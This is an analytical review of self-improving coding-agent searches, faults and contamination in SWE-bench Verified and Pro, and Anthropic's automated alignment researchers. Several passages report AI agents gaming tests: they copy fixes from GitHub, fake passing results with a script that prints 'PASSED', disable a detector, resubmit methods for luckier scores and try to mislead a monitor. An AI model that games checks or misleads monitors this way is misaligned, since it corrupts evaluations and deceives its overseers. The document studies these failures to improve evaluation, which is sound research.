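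The variants of ELITE that Ren and colleagues tested also cast doubt on fitting as the whole explanation. Each of these variants had only one search:

| How the next version is made | Uses task results | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One change, no combining | no | 81.7% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| A model picks one of seven | no | 83.3% | 68.0% | 64.0% |
| SIFT's pairwise method picks one of seven | no | 85.0% | 72.0% | 46.0% |
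| Tests on 30 Pro tasks pick one of seven | yes | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |

The variant that made one change per generation gained 21.7 points on Pro and nothing on the other benchmarks. The older systems showed much the same pattern, but here it cannot come from fitting to Pro results, because the variant had no access to them. The starting agent may have had weaknesses that mattered more on Pro. Its score of 60.0 per cent on Pro may also have been unluckily low, as Ren and colleagues give only one score for it on each benchmark.

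The variant that picked versions by their test scores is closer to a direct test of score-based selection. It beat full ELITE by 6.1 points on Pro but trailed it by 3.3 on Verified and 7.3 on Polyglot. Fitting to Pro would produce this pattern, but the deficits amount to about two tasks on Verified and four on Polyglot, in a single search. Combining several changes may contribute as much to ELITE's better transfer as ignoring scores does.

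Results with a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, are more favourable to the older systems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine gained 6.0 points on Verified and 8.0 on Polyglot, compared with ELITE's 8.7 and 11.3. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 6.0 points on Verified and none on Polyglot. Each older system had only one search with Qwen, so these differences are less certain than those with DeepSeek.

The researchers' choices could also have fitted ELITE somewhat to the benchmarks. They tried three, five, seven and nine changes per generation, and seven gave the highest average over the three benchmarks. If they chose seven after seeing those results, the benchmarks influenced ELITE's design even though the loop used no scores.

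### Held-out results from other systems

The Terminal-Bench study by Wang and colleagues provides independent evidence that scaffolds can be fitted to the tasks used to select them. They divided the benchmark's 89 tasks into 45 for the search, 10 for choosing the final scaffold and 34 for measurement. Scaffold changes appeared to help on the search tasks, but the average score of three models on the measurement tasks was 63.2 per cent both before and after the search. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) reports that several earlier studies also found that gains shrank or vanished on new tasks. Its remedy is to draw every batch of search tasks from five benchmarks, so that each change has to suit different kinds of work.

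Selection by score does not always fail in this way. *DarwinX* (2026) used 94 tasks for its search and 41 others for measurement, and the evolved scaffold solved three more of the 41 with each of two models. The gain is small, but it is mildly encouraging that it appeared with both models.

The original Darwin Gödel Machine also transferred better than its 2026 re-run. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the agent selected on SWE-bench doubled the starting agent's Polyglot score. The starting agent solved only 14.2 per cent of the exercises, so basic improvements to its editing tools could help on almost any task. The agent in the re-run already solved 64 per cent of the Polyglot exercises. Once an agent has the obvious improvements, a larger share of the further changes selected may be specific to the benchmark.

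### Time and money

The table shows what one search used with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. ELITE's time is an average over its three searches, while the figures for each older system come from a single search:

| System | Task runs during search | Tokens | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 810 | 2,900 million | 43 hours | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 800 | 2,100 million | 16 hours | $30 |
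| ELITE | 0 | 80 million | 4.9 hours | $8 |

The Darwin Gödel Machine's re-run cost $45, compared with about $22,000 for the original run in 2025, but the runs differed in model, tasks and length, so the same search has not necessarily become almost 500 times cheaper. The original used Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, at about $5.80 per task run. The re-run used a far cheaper model on different tasks and cost less than 6 cents per task run, including the writing of changes. It was also much shorter, producing about 25 candidates at the reported rate of 0.58 changes an hour. The original produced 80, and its tests took at least 2,850 task runs.

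ELITE therefore reduced the cost of a search from $45 or $30 to $8. With Qwen-3.7-Plus, an ELITE search cost $20, compared with $125 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and $90 for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. The saving would matter more with an expensive model or a benchmark whose tasks take hours.

The time comparison depends partly on the settings. The Darwin Gödel Machine wrote one change at a time, while ELITE wrote up to seven in parallel. ELITE also stopped after ten generations, whereas the older systems stopped at around 800 task runs. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that these budgets are not equivalent.

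A developer still has to test the finished agent, even though the search runs no tests. At the re-run's price, testing one agent once on all 160 tasks would cost up to $9, slightly more than the search that produced it. Without this test, the developer would have no evidence that the new agent was better than the old one.

### Unreliable changes and a single line of descent

After the search ended, Ren and colleagues tested all seven versions behind the first accepted update to see what the individual changes were worth. Six scored between 76.7 and 83.3 per cent on the 60 Pro tasks, while the seventh solved only two tasks (3.3 per cent). The combined version scored 81.7 per cent, so it had avoided whatever disabled the seventh, but it did slightly worse than the best separate version.

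Only five of the ten generations in this run produced an update. In three of the others, the model failed to produce a usable set of proposals, and in two the final checks rejected the combined version. Two of the five accepted updates lowered the score. The run ended at 86.7 per cent, only 5 points, or three tasks, above the score after the first update.

A run that used Claude Opus 5.5 with a different scaffold, mini-swe-agent, improved more gradually. Its Pro score rose from 71.7 per cent to 73.3 after the first accepted update, 80.0 after the third and 83.3 after the sixth. The final agent also gained 8 points on Verified and 6 on Polyglot. This is better evidence of continued improvement than the DeepSeek run, but it comes from one search, with no competing system for comparison.

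ELITE cannot detect during a search that an update has made the agent worse. It also keeps a single line of descent, so every later generation builds on the weaker version, and the agent recovers only if later changes happen to repair the damage. The Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, can return to an earlier version in its archive. Ren and colleagues suggest adding an archive to ELITE, but without scores the system would still have to decide from the code which old version to return to.

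Two experiments give reason to be cautious about that judgment. When the Terminal-Bench researchers had models revise scaffolds without any test results, GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3 to 69.7 per cent, and they concluded that revision probably needs a reliable outside signal. The outcome may differ from ELITE's because their method repeatedly revised one scaffold based on past attempts, whereas ELITE compares several finished implementations. In a smaller experiment, *Local-First RSI* (Kong, 2026) planted 11 fake improvements designed to fool a grader. A model acting as judge accepted eight of them and never chose the real improvement, while a fixed test that measured the output rejected all 11 fakes and kept the real one every time. The judge was a fairly small model running on a personal computer, so a stronger one might do better.

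The ELITE preprint appeared on 17 November 2026, and no one seems to have independently replicated it by early December. A replication with more searches and several hundred held-out tasks would be relatively cheap at DeepSeek's prices.

A small test on real tasks could guard against the worst failures. If an agent normally solves 80 per cent of tasks, its chance of solving two or fewer out of ten is less than 1 in 10,000, while an agent that solves 3.3 per cent would almost always score that low. Running ten tasks would cost about 56 cents per accepted update at the re-run's price. This would reliably detect a collapse in performance, but not a drop of a few percentage points.

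## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks that lost their reliability

The Darwin Gödel Machine, SICA and the Huxley-Gödel Machine all selected versions by their results on SWE-bench tasks, and Ren and colleagues later re-ran two of these systems on SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and recommended Pro as its successor in February 2026. By July it had retracted that recommendation too, because its engineers found that both benchmarks often marked correct solutions as wrong.

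### The screening behind Verified

Developers wrote each of SWE-bench's hidden tests to confirm a particular repair, sometimes after a discussion that the coding agent never sees. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that a function ignored its "copy" setting. The hidden test requires the function to warn that the setting will be removed in a later version, in the exact words the developers settled on while reviewing the repair. The user didn't ask for a warning, so an agent would have to guess the wording.

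To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 Python developers examine 1,699 of the original 2,294. Three developers rated each task on whether the description was clear enough and whether the tests might reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any one of the three raised a serious objection. The screening removed 68.3 per cent of the tasks, leaving about 540, and OpenAI published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. With the best available scaffold, GPT-4o solved 33.2 per cent of the new set, compared with 16 per cent of the original. Verified has a larger share of easy tasks, which explains part of the difference. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as they should if the screening had removed impossible tasks.

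By February 2026 the best score was 80.9 per cent, only 6 points higher than six months earlier. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks.

### The audit of February 2026

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks, chosen because the company's model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. At least 82 of the tasks (59.4 per cent) had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. In 49 of these 82, the tests required particular implementation details, in 26 they checked functions that the description did not mention, and the other seven had various faults.

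OpenAI found faults in 82 of the 138 tasks it audited, or 59.4 per cent. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported this as 59.4 per cent of the whole benchmark, but the 82 tasks make up 16.4 per cent of the 500. OpenAI chose the 138 because o3 often failed them, and such tasks are more likely than others to be faulty. It did not audit the other 362. Since o3 solved those consistently, their tests accept at least some solutions, but they may also accept wrong ones.

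Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified now labels the benchmark "Flawed" and cites Epoch's earlier estimate that 5 to 10 per cent of the tasks contain errors.

### The rise and retraction of Pro

OpenAI advised other developers to report results on Pro instead of Verified. Scale AI, a company that produces data and tests for AI developers, had released Pro in September 2025 as a harder benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, some of them start-ups' private code. The public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects. Many repairs span several files and could take a professional hours or days. When Pro was released, GPT-5 had the best score, 23.3 per cent.

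Scale Labs built the tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro* by searching each project's history for pairs of consecutive versions in which new tests went from failing to passing. Experts then wrote a problem statement and a list of requirements for each task, so that an agent would have the information it needed.

One day after OpenAI's recommendation, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported a Claude-assisted audit of 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks. In many cases, the tests barely checked the requested function. The listed requirements also went well beyond what the tests covered.

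OpenAI published its own audit in July 2026, after the best score on the public tasks had risen to 80.3 per cent in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents that could run the code examined these, and a researcher, who made the final decision on each, found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers examined each of the 286 and found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI summarised the two results as about 30 per cent. It published this estimate without an outside check, and neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

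In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 731 tasks for Scale AI and Reflection AI, and repaired or removed 480. About half of the 480 had problems with the grading software or the test environment. In another 156, or 21 per cent of the benchmark, the tests required something that the instructions left out or contradicted.

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) used two language models to check the description and tests of every task in both benchmarks. A task was flagged if both models judged that its tests would reject some reasonable, correct repair. In one flagged task, a user reports that a Django form crashes when someone enters an extremely large year. The test requires the repaired code to return exactly "0-0-0", a value the bug report never mentions. On tasks whose status was already known, the two models together caught 89 per cent of the overly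 strict ones and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of the sound ones. The 4 per cent figure comes from Verified, so it could differ on Pro.

| Audit | Tasks reviewed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 Verified tasks that o3 often failed | at least 59.4% of the 138 faulty |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | 286 suspicious tasks out of 731 in Pro | 27.4% or 34.1% of the 731 broken |
| Dan and colleagues | all 731 Pro tasks | 21% with missing or contradictory requirements |
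| Aggarwal and Hu | all 500 Verified tasks | 23% with overly strict tests |
| Aggarwal and Hu | all 731 Pro tasks | 35% with overly strict tests |

### How a task can be faulty

Some tests are too narrow. One Verified task is to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, show type information in its diagrams. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that the original developer made up for the repair. A patch that does the same job with a differently named function fails before any test runs.

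In other tasks, the description leaves out part of the work. A developer of SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three faults in a function with a single change. The benchmark task describes only one of the faults, but its tests cover all three. OpenAI's models often fixed the described fault and failed the tests for the other two.

Instructions can also contradict the tests. One Pro task specifies the exact spacing for entries in a table of contents and gives examples that begin with one space. The hidden tests require two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails. In a task from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, the tests require a wrong answer. Code passes only if it treats the statement "3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4" as false, because the project's developers had made that mistake and only corrected it later.

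Tests that are too loose can accept incorrect patches. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, is to let people register with an invitation but no email address. The tests always supply an email address, so a patch that still requires one could pass.

The grading software can also fail a good patch. Dan and colleagues found 44 runs in which an agent had edited a file that the hidden tests also needed to change. The grader couldn't install the tests and recorded a failure.

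### What faulty tests do to selection

If the tests for a share *f* of the tasks reject every correct solution, an agent that works honestly cannot score above 1 − *f*, which is 70 per cent when *f* is 30 per cent. This limit is an inference from OpenAI's figures, not OpenAI's own calculation. The published score of 80.3 per cent exceeds it, so the calculation needs correcting.

The limit needs correcting because OpenAI's audit also counts tasks as "broken" when their tests are too loose. Loose tests let wrong solutions pass, so they do not lower the limit. The agents judged them the main fault in 4.1 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, and the engineers in 9.4 per cent. Excluding these tasks, *f* is about 23 to 25 per cent and the limit about 75 to 77 per cent. A score of 80.3 per cent means passing about 587 tasks. Even an agent that solved every task without such faults must have passed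 at least 26 to 36 tasks whose faults should have made a correct solution fail.

This is possible because an overly strict test rejects many correct solutions but not necessarily all of them. An agent may hit on the expected name or wording by following the project's habits, by luck, by remembering the original repair or by looking it up. On average, the 30 best submissions to Verified solved 31 per cent of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged, and 88 per cent of the others. If *q* is the chance of matching the hidden detail, the limit becomes:

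highest expected score = (1 − *f*) + *f* × *q*

With *f* at 24 per cent and *q* at 31 per cent, the limit is about 83 per cent. This is only a rough guide for Pro, because the value of *q* comes from Verified.

On the same figures, an agent that solves 60 per cent of the sound tasks could gain another 30 points from them and about 17 from the faulty ones. Once it solves 95 per cent of the sound tasks, it can gain only about 4 more points from them, but the 17 from the faulty tasks are still available. Selection would then mostly reward changes that help the agent match unstated details. Some of these changes, such as copying the style of nearby error messages, might be useful anywhere, but others, such as prompting the model to recall how the project later solved the problem, would be useless on new work. This may partly explain why agents selected on Pro gained so little on other benchmarks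 in the comparison with ELITE, although Ren and colleagues do not report which tasks produced the gains.

A task that every version fails does not affect their ranking, but running it still costs money. If 15 of 60 tasks are impossible, testing one candidate on them wastes about $87 at the Darwin Gödel Machine's price of $5.80 per task run, and only 45 tasks remain to distinguish good versions from lucky ones.

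Faulty tests can change the ranking when some agents pass them and others do not. Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the flagged tests in Verified, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the reported fault. Of these, 61 per cent passed. If all the patches that passed were correct, each of the top 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 tasks, and 28 submissions would change places. The real effect is probably smaller, because loosening any test lets some wrong patches through. When the model loosened tests that neither judge had flagged, 29 per cent of the failed patches passed. Tests that are too weak can also change the ranking. Aggarwal and Hu cite SWE-ABS, a study whose stronger tests rejected about 20 per cent of the patches that the original tests had accepted, which changed the rank of all 30 submissions.

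### Contamination and copied repairs

Contamination means that a model saw benchmark tasks or their solutions during training. SWE-bench tasks come from public projects, and OpenAI had warned of this risk when it released Verified. For the 2026 audit, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task, trying different prompts for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the task description.

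One such task was to fix the Django bug that let usernames end in an invisible line break. When GPT-5 gave Gemini the task's identifier, Gemini produced the corrected pattern and the line numbers of the change. Gemini's pattern kept the old start symbol, as did the final fix after the reviewer's comment.

The evidence shows that contamination exists, but OpenAI does not say how many tasks were affected. GPT-5 could also see the correct repair while asking the questions, although another model checked that it had not revealed too much.

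Memory is especially useful when the tests are unfair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One requires a new setting called "edit_only", which the task description does not ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django might have added such a setting around version 4.1.

Contamination could distort comparisons between versions of an agent even if they all use the same model and so have memorised the same repairs. GPT-5 drew out memorised repairs by varying its prompts, and a self-improving system varies prompts too. It could find, by chance, wording that makes the model recall more repairs, and selection would keep that wording.

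SWE-bench Pro uses public projects with licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes the code to share it on the same terms. This was meant to avoid contamination, on the reasoning that AI companies would be unlikely to train on such code. In February 2026, OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of contamination in Pro than in Verified, and no model reproduced a complete repair word for word. The risk remains because the public repairs are older than the models now being tested on them.

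An agent with internet access can download a repair instead of remembering it. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the Pro tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks, a drop of 114, or almost 16 per cent of the benchmark. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, reports that Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent when Cursor, which makes a code editor, restricted internet access and hid the project history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because some models copied solutions from project histories.

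Blocking the internet does not prevent every kind of test gaming. Pro's original grader ran in the environment the agent had just used. Dan and colleagues showed that a script could get full marks without editing the project, by replacing the Python program with one that printed "PASSED". Some agents that could not download software made a fake copy of it outside their patch. The revised benchmark applies each patch to a clean copy of the project, so changes outside the patch have no effect.

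### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best agents solve nearly everything that can be solved, so their scores no longer distinguish them. The repaired version of Pro was close to saturation from the start. Claude Opus 5 solved 638 of the 642 tasks (99.4 per cent).

If a self-improving system started from that agent and found a perfect successor, the new version would win on four tasks and lose on none. Two equally good versions would produce a split that uneven by chance one time in eight, so the result would not be statistically significant. Four wins would also be too few to pass the stricter test in *PACE*.

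Weaker models have more room to improve. Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 solved 87.2 per cent of the tasks and Inkling, an open model, solved 89.9 per cent. Dan and colleagues also singled out 51 hard tasks, on which scores ranged from 52.9 to 98.0 per cent. Scores on these tasks distinguish the weaker systems from the leaders, but not among the top four.

Saturation is a particular problem for systems that change only the scaffold. Dan and colleagues ran three open models in three scaffolds each, on all 642 tasks. Scaffold choice explained 0.3 per cent of the variation in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7 per cent for the model and 32 per cent for the task. Two models' scores changed by less than 2 points between scaffolds, while Inkling's changed by 7.5. The scaffold had a larger effect on token use, with Kimi K3 using 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in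 another. All three scaffolds were well developed, so a search that began with a crude agent could still find larger gains, but one that began with a good agent might find little to improve except token use.

### Benchmark tasks and a company's own work

Even a sound benchmark can mislead a search if its tasks differ from the work the agent will do. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) shows that 850 of the 2,294 tasks in the original SWE-bench, or 37 per cent, come from Django and another 386 come from SymPy.

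If a change to the scaffold raised an agent's success rate by 10 points on Django tasks and lowered it by 3 points on everything else, the agent's score on the original SWE-bench would rise by almost 2 points. The system would probably keep the change, even though the agent would be worse for a company that does not use Django.

Most of the tasks in Verified are also short. Its annotators estimated that an experienced developer could finish 196 of the 500 in under 15 minutes. Pro has longer tasks and more programming languages but, like SWE-bench, includes only changes that came with new tests. Much of a company's work produces no such tests, for example moving customer records to a new database or tidying up old, untested code. Passing tests also does not show whether a project's maintainers would accept the code, which METR has studied separately.

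The benchmarks also leave out conversation. OpenAI points out that the original reports and fixes often came out of long discussions. An agent at work could ask a colleague to clarify an unclear request, but on SWE-bench there is nobody to ask, so a scaffold that learned when to ask would not score higher.

### Replacements and what they cost

Repairing an existing benchmark takes skilled labour. For the new version of Pro, 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking 200 tasks that AI agents had flagged, about two hours per task. When they corrected an instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution had to solve the task from the new text. In the finished benchmark, the original code fixes pass all 642 tasks, an empty patch fails all of them, and at least one agent solves each task. This is good evidence that the tasks are solvable, although Scale AI was checking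 its own product. Correcting the benchmark cannot remove anything the models have memorised.

Automatic audits need less labour, but they are better at finding faults than at fixing them. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit of 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection for training coding agents. To show that a task's tests were unfair, an AI agent had to write an alternative repair and run the tests on it. The audit flagged 1,091 tasks, or 48 per cent, as having tests that rejected correct repairs. Only 184 of 588 attempts to add the missing requirements to the task descriptions passed the audit's checks.

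A developer with little time could start by checking the tasks that every version fails. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 85 per cent of the Verified tasks that none of the top 30 submissions solved, but only 5 per cent of the tasks that at least 90 per cent of those submissions solved.

New tasks avoid some of these problems. OpenAI now recommends benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models, and it is investing in private ones. Its example is GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark for which professionals write private tasks and trained reviewers grade the answers. OpenAI calls this approach resource-intensive but does not say what it costs.

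ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, avoids unclear requirements in a different way. In each of its 200 tasks, the agent receives a program it can run but not read, along with the instructions for users, and has to write a program that behaves the same way. If the agent is unsure about the expected behaviour, it can often check by running the original. But one attempt may take six hours, so testing a candidate on 50 tasks could take up to 300 hours of running time. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* is a new set of 50 tasks with extra checks on fairness and test gaming. Vetto, which sells such tasks, acknowledges that some of the programs' code may have been in the models' training data.

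A company could also build its own benchmark by turning bugs its engineers have already fixed into tasks like those in SWE-bench. The tasks would resemble the company's real work, and private code is less likely to have been in a model's training data. But tests taken from past fixes would probably have the same flaws as SWE-bench's. If screening removed tasks at the same rate as in 2024, the company would need about 315 old bug reports to get 100 usable tasks. With 100 tasks, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 points between two versions, unless it paired the results.

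This last approach is largely untested for self-improving systems. The systems in the earlier sections all used public benchmarks or tasks prepared by researchers. Of the 108 methods that Zhou and colleagues examined, 99 learn from the results of running code, and only five use human judgments such as code reviews. A company that tried this approach would have an advantage over the makers of public benchmarks, because its engineers keep repairing new faults. It could test the finished agent on faults they repaired after the search ended, which neither the model nor the scaffold could have seen.

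## Anthropic's automated researchers and changes to a model's training

A new scaffold can be tested as soon as an agent has written it. A change to a model's weights takes longer to test because each candidate first needs a training run, a step that the developers of the Darwin Gödel Machine postponed. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents at Anthropic that carry out these training runs, mostly on small models. The agents look for ways to train unwanted behaviour out of other models, as part of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend.

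### Ten behaviours and five small models

The agents run on Claude Opus 4.8, which stays the same throughout, so they form a fixed improver and not a system that edits itself. They change five freely available models with about 2 to 7 billion weights each. Chen and colleagues chose ten unwanted behaviours that public benchmarks already measure, and matched each with a model that had plenty of room to improve. The last column shows how far the best method moved the model from its starting score towards a perfect one:

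| Behaviour | What the model does wrong | Methods tried | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | states something it privately knows to be false when under pressure | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection | obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 151 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | complies with a harmful request in disguise | 152 | 67% |
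| Social bias | lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 170 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination | makes claims that its source does not support | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | answers confidently when it does not know | 188 | 39% |
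| Sycophancy | gives up a true answer to agree with the user | 221 | 26% |

For each behaviour, five agents work in parallel for up to 48 hours and share their results. An agent picks a method, describes it in a short paper before any result exists, and submits a program that trains the small model. It may choose the training procedure and the data, but it may not use benchmark data. It also may not train the small model on text from Claude or any larger model, because the small model could then imitate a better-behaved one. A monitoring model reads the code and blocks methods that break these rules. Each approved method is used to train the small model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a powerful data-centre GPU, and a separate program scores the result.

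### How the agents' methods were scored

Each behaviour has three to five benchmarks that serve as the selection set. For each benchmark, scored from 0 to 1, the evaluator calculates:

share of gap closed = (new score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

A model that goes from 0.60 to 0.80 has closed half the gap to 1.00. The evaluator takes the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. Shares of 80, 50 and 10 per cent give 34 per cent, compared with an ordinary average of 47. A method that leaves even one benchmark unimproved gets an overall score of zero.

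This rule matters because success on one benchmark may not carry over to any other. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap. On two other benchmarks the team had not trained for, the figures were −11.9 and 2.0 per cent.

A method must also pass a check on general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following. It fails only if the trained model's confidence interval on one of these tests lies entirely below the original model's. Each test has 200 or 300 questions, so a method can pass despite a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell under all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. In the first version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen and colleagues described general capability as preserved, but they now describe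 it as "largely" preserved.

Each behaviour has one further benchmark that the agents never see. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten of these held-out benchmarks. Chen and colleagues also used the held-out scores to choose between leading methods, so they treat Petri as the final test. In this open-source tool, one model invents situations meant to provoke bad behaviour and another judges the conversation. The selected methods did better than the untrained models on almost every behaviour and conversation length. The same version of Claude played both roles in Petri, so any blind spot it has would affect the whole audit.

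### The comparison with 28 human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the behaviours, from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On all seven behaviours, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. A person who could run the check might have noticed and fixed the problem. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it is probably too high. Anthropic's chart for deception widens the gap further by comparing the agents' best results, which average 85 per cent, with an average human idea,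 at 20 per cent. Anthropic puts the agents' advantage at 20 per cent when it compares their best results with the best human ideas.

The agents' main advantage was probably that they could test about 150 variations. Originality does not seem to explain their success. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods used the same published technique, and on deception their best method shared its central idea with the best human proposal. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference over 30 runs.

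Testing on this scale is affordable because the models are small. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents cost at most $960 over 48 hours. One human idea could cost $1,200, at $150 an hour for eight hours. Chen and colleagues do not give the cost of the GPUs. Training 160 methods at half an hour each would take about 80 GPU-hours, plus the time for scoring.

### A weaker model trains a stronger one

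In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This version had received some initial alignment training but not most of Anthropic's usual programme. The agent could change only the training data, to keep trials fast. It had to improve all ten behaviours together, without making any of them significantly worse or causing the model to refuse harmless requests more often.

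The agent tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 training examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, and closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect Petri score. The released Opus 4.8, after its full training, reaches 72 per cent. Chen and colleagues give no compute cost for the experiment.

Anthropic calls the winning solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. That seems to refer to the number of training examples, and production training has to address far more than ten behaviours. Chen and colleagues make a more modest comparison with published training procedures for open models, which used about 300,000 and 1.4 million human or machine preferences between answers, or about 125 and 580 times as many examples as the winning solution.

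The 65 per cent figure is probably too high, because it is the best of more than 50 attempts on the same kind of audit. The researchers also did not check whether the improvement survives later training on other tasks, which a developer would need to know before using the method in a product.

### From cheap trials to expensive confirmation

Most developers could not afford to try 150 methods on a full-sized model. They could instead try them all on a small model and confirm only the best few on a large one. Two of Chen and colleagues' experiments help estimate how much compute this would save. For a week, they ran 12 agents on a model with 32 billion weights and another 12 on one with 72 billion, giving each agent eight H100 GPUs, for a total of about 16,100 GPU-hours per model. The first run produced 341 candidates and the second 227, so each candidate took about 47 GPU-hours in the first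 run and 71 in the second. On the small models, each candidate would take about 1.5 GPU-hours, even if every agent reserved its GPU for the full 48 hours.

| Approach | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Test 160 methods on the 72-billion model | 11,360 |
| Test 160 on a small model, then five on the 72-billion model | 595 |

The second approach uses about one-nineteenth of the computation, but it works only if the ranking on the small model predicts the ranking on the large one. If the two rankings are unrelated, the five finalists are no better than five methods drawn at random.

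Chen and colleagues tested whether each selected method transferred to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvement on the held-out benchmark remained in all ten cases. This is encouraging, but the largest of these models had only 14 billion weights, so the tests did not cover models the size of commercial systems.

In an earlier Anthropic study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. The weak model had 0.5 billion weights and the strong one had 4 billion. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than the weak one, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days of adjusting known methods. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 in computing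 and model fees.

Wen and colleagues then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems. It improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. This method had scored 0.78 in the small trials, compared with 0.97 for the best method, but The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported the result as a failure of the best method. Nobody has reported how the 0.97 method would perform at that scale.

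The method corrects the weak model's mistakes by checking them against the strong model's own preferences. It failed on the production data because those preferences were too faint to correct much, though they had been clear enough to be useful in the small trials. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked the model for its preferences in too simple a way, so a better version might still work. They also found that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data in the trial, so a method can win small trials repeatedly without cheating and still fail where those features are missing.

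Small trials can also reject methods that would have worked. Wen and colleagues found that some approaches failed mostly because the small models lacked the ability they required, and that these approaches might succeed with stronger models. A developer who retests only the methods that succeeded in small trials would miss them.

The methods ranked highest at small scale are also not necessarily much better than those in the middle. Chen and colleagues ran Petri audits on methods from different places in the ranking. For prompt injection, the middle-ranked method lowered the harm score from 8.7 to 2.5, on a scale from 1 to 10, and the top-ranked method lowered it to 2.1. For deception, the middle-ranked method did slightly better than the top-ranked one. Only four methods were audited for each behaviour, but the results suggest that a varied group of good methods may be a better choice for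 expensive tests than the top few.

On large models, side effects may determine which candidate is selected. In the 32-billion-parameter run, the highest-scoring model reached 48.0 but refused too many harmless requests. The best model that passed every check scored 21.6. Excessive refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections, so without that check the search would have chosen a model that looked much safer largely because it refused more requests.

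### Why a low rate of test gaming matters

Some of the automated researchers tried to game their tests, as did the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that disabled its detector. Chen and colleagues had Claude models examine the logs of 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, and found test gaming in 39 (2.4 per cent). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In others, the agent imitated a benchmark's format in its training data or tried to mislead the monitor. Some attempts involved more than one of these tactics.

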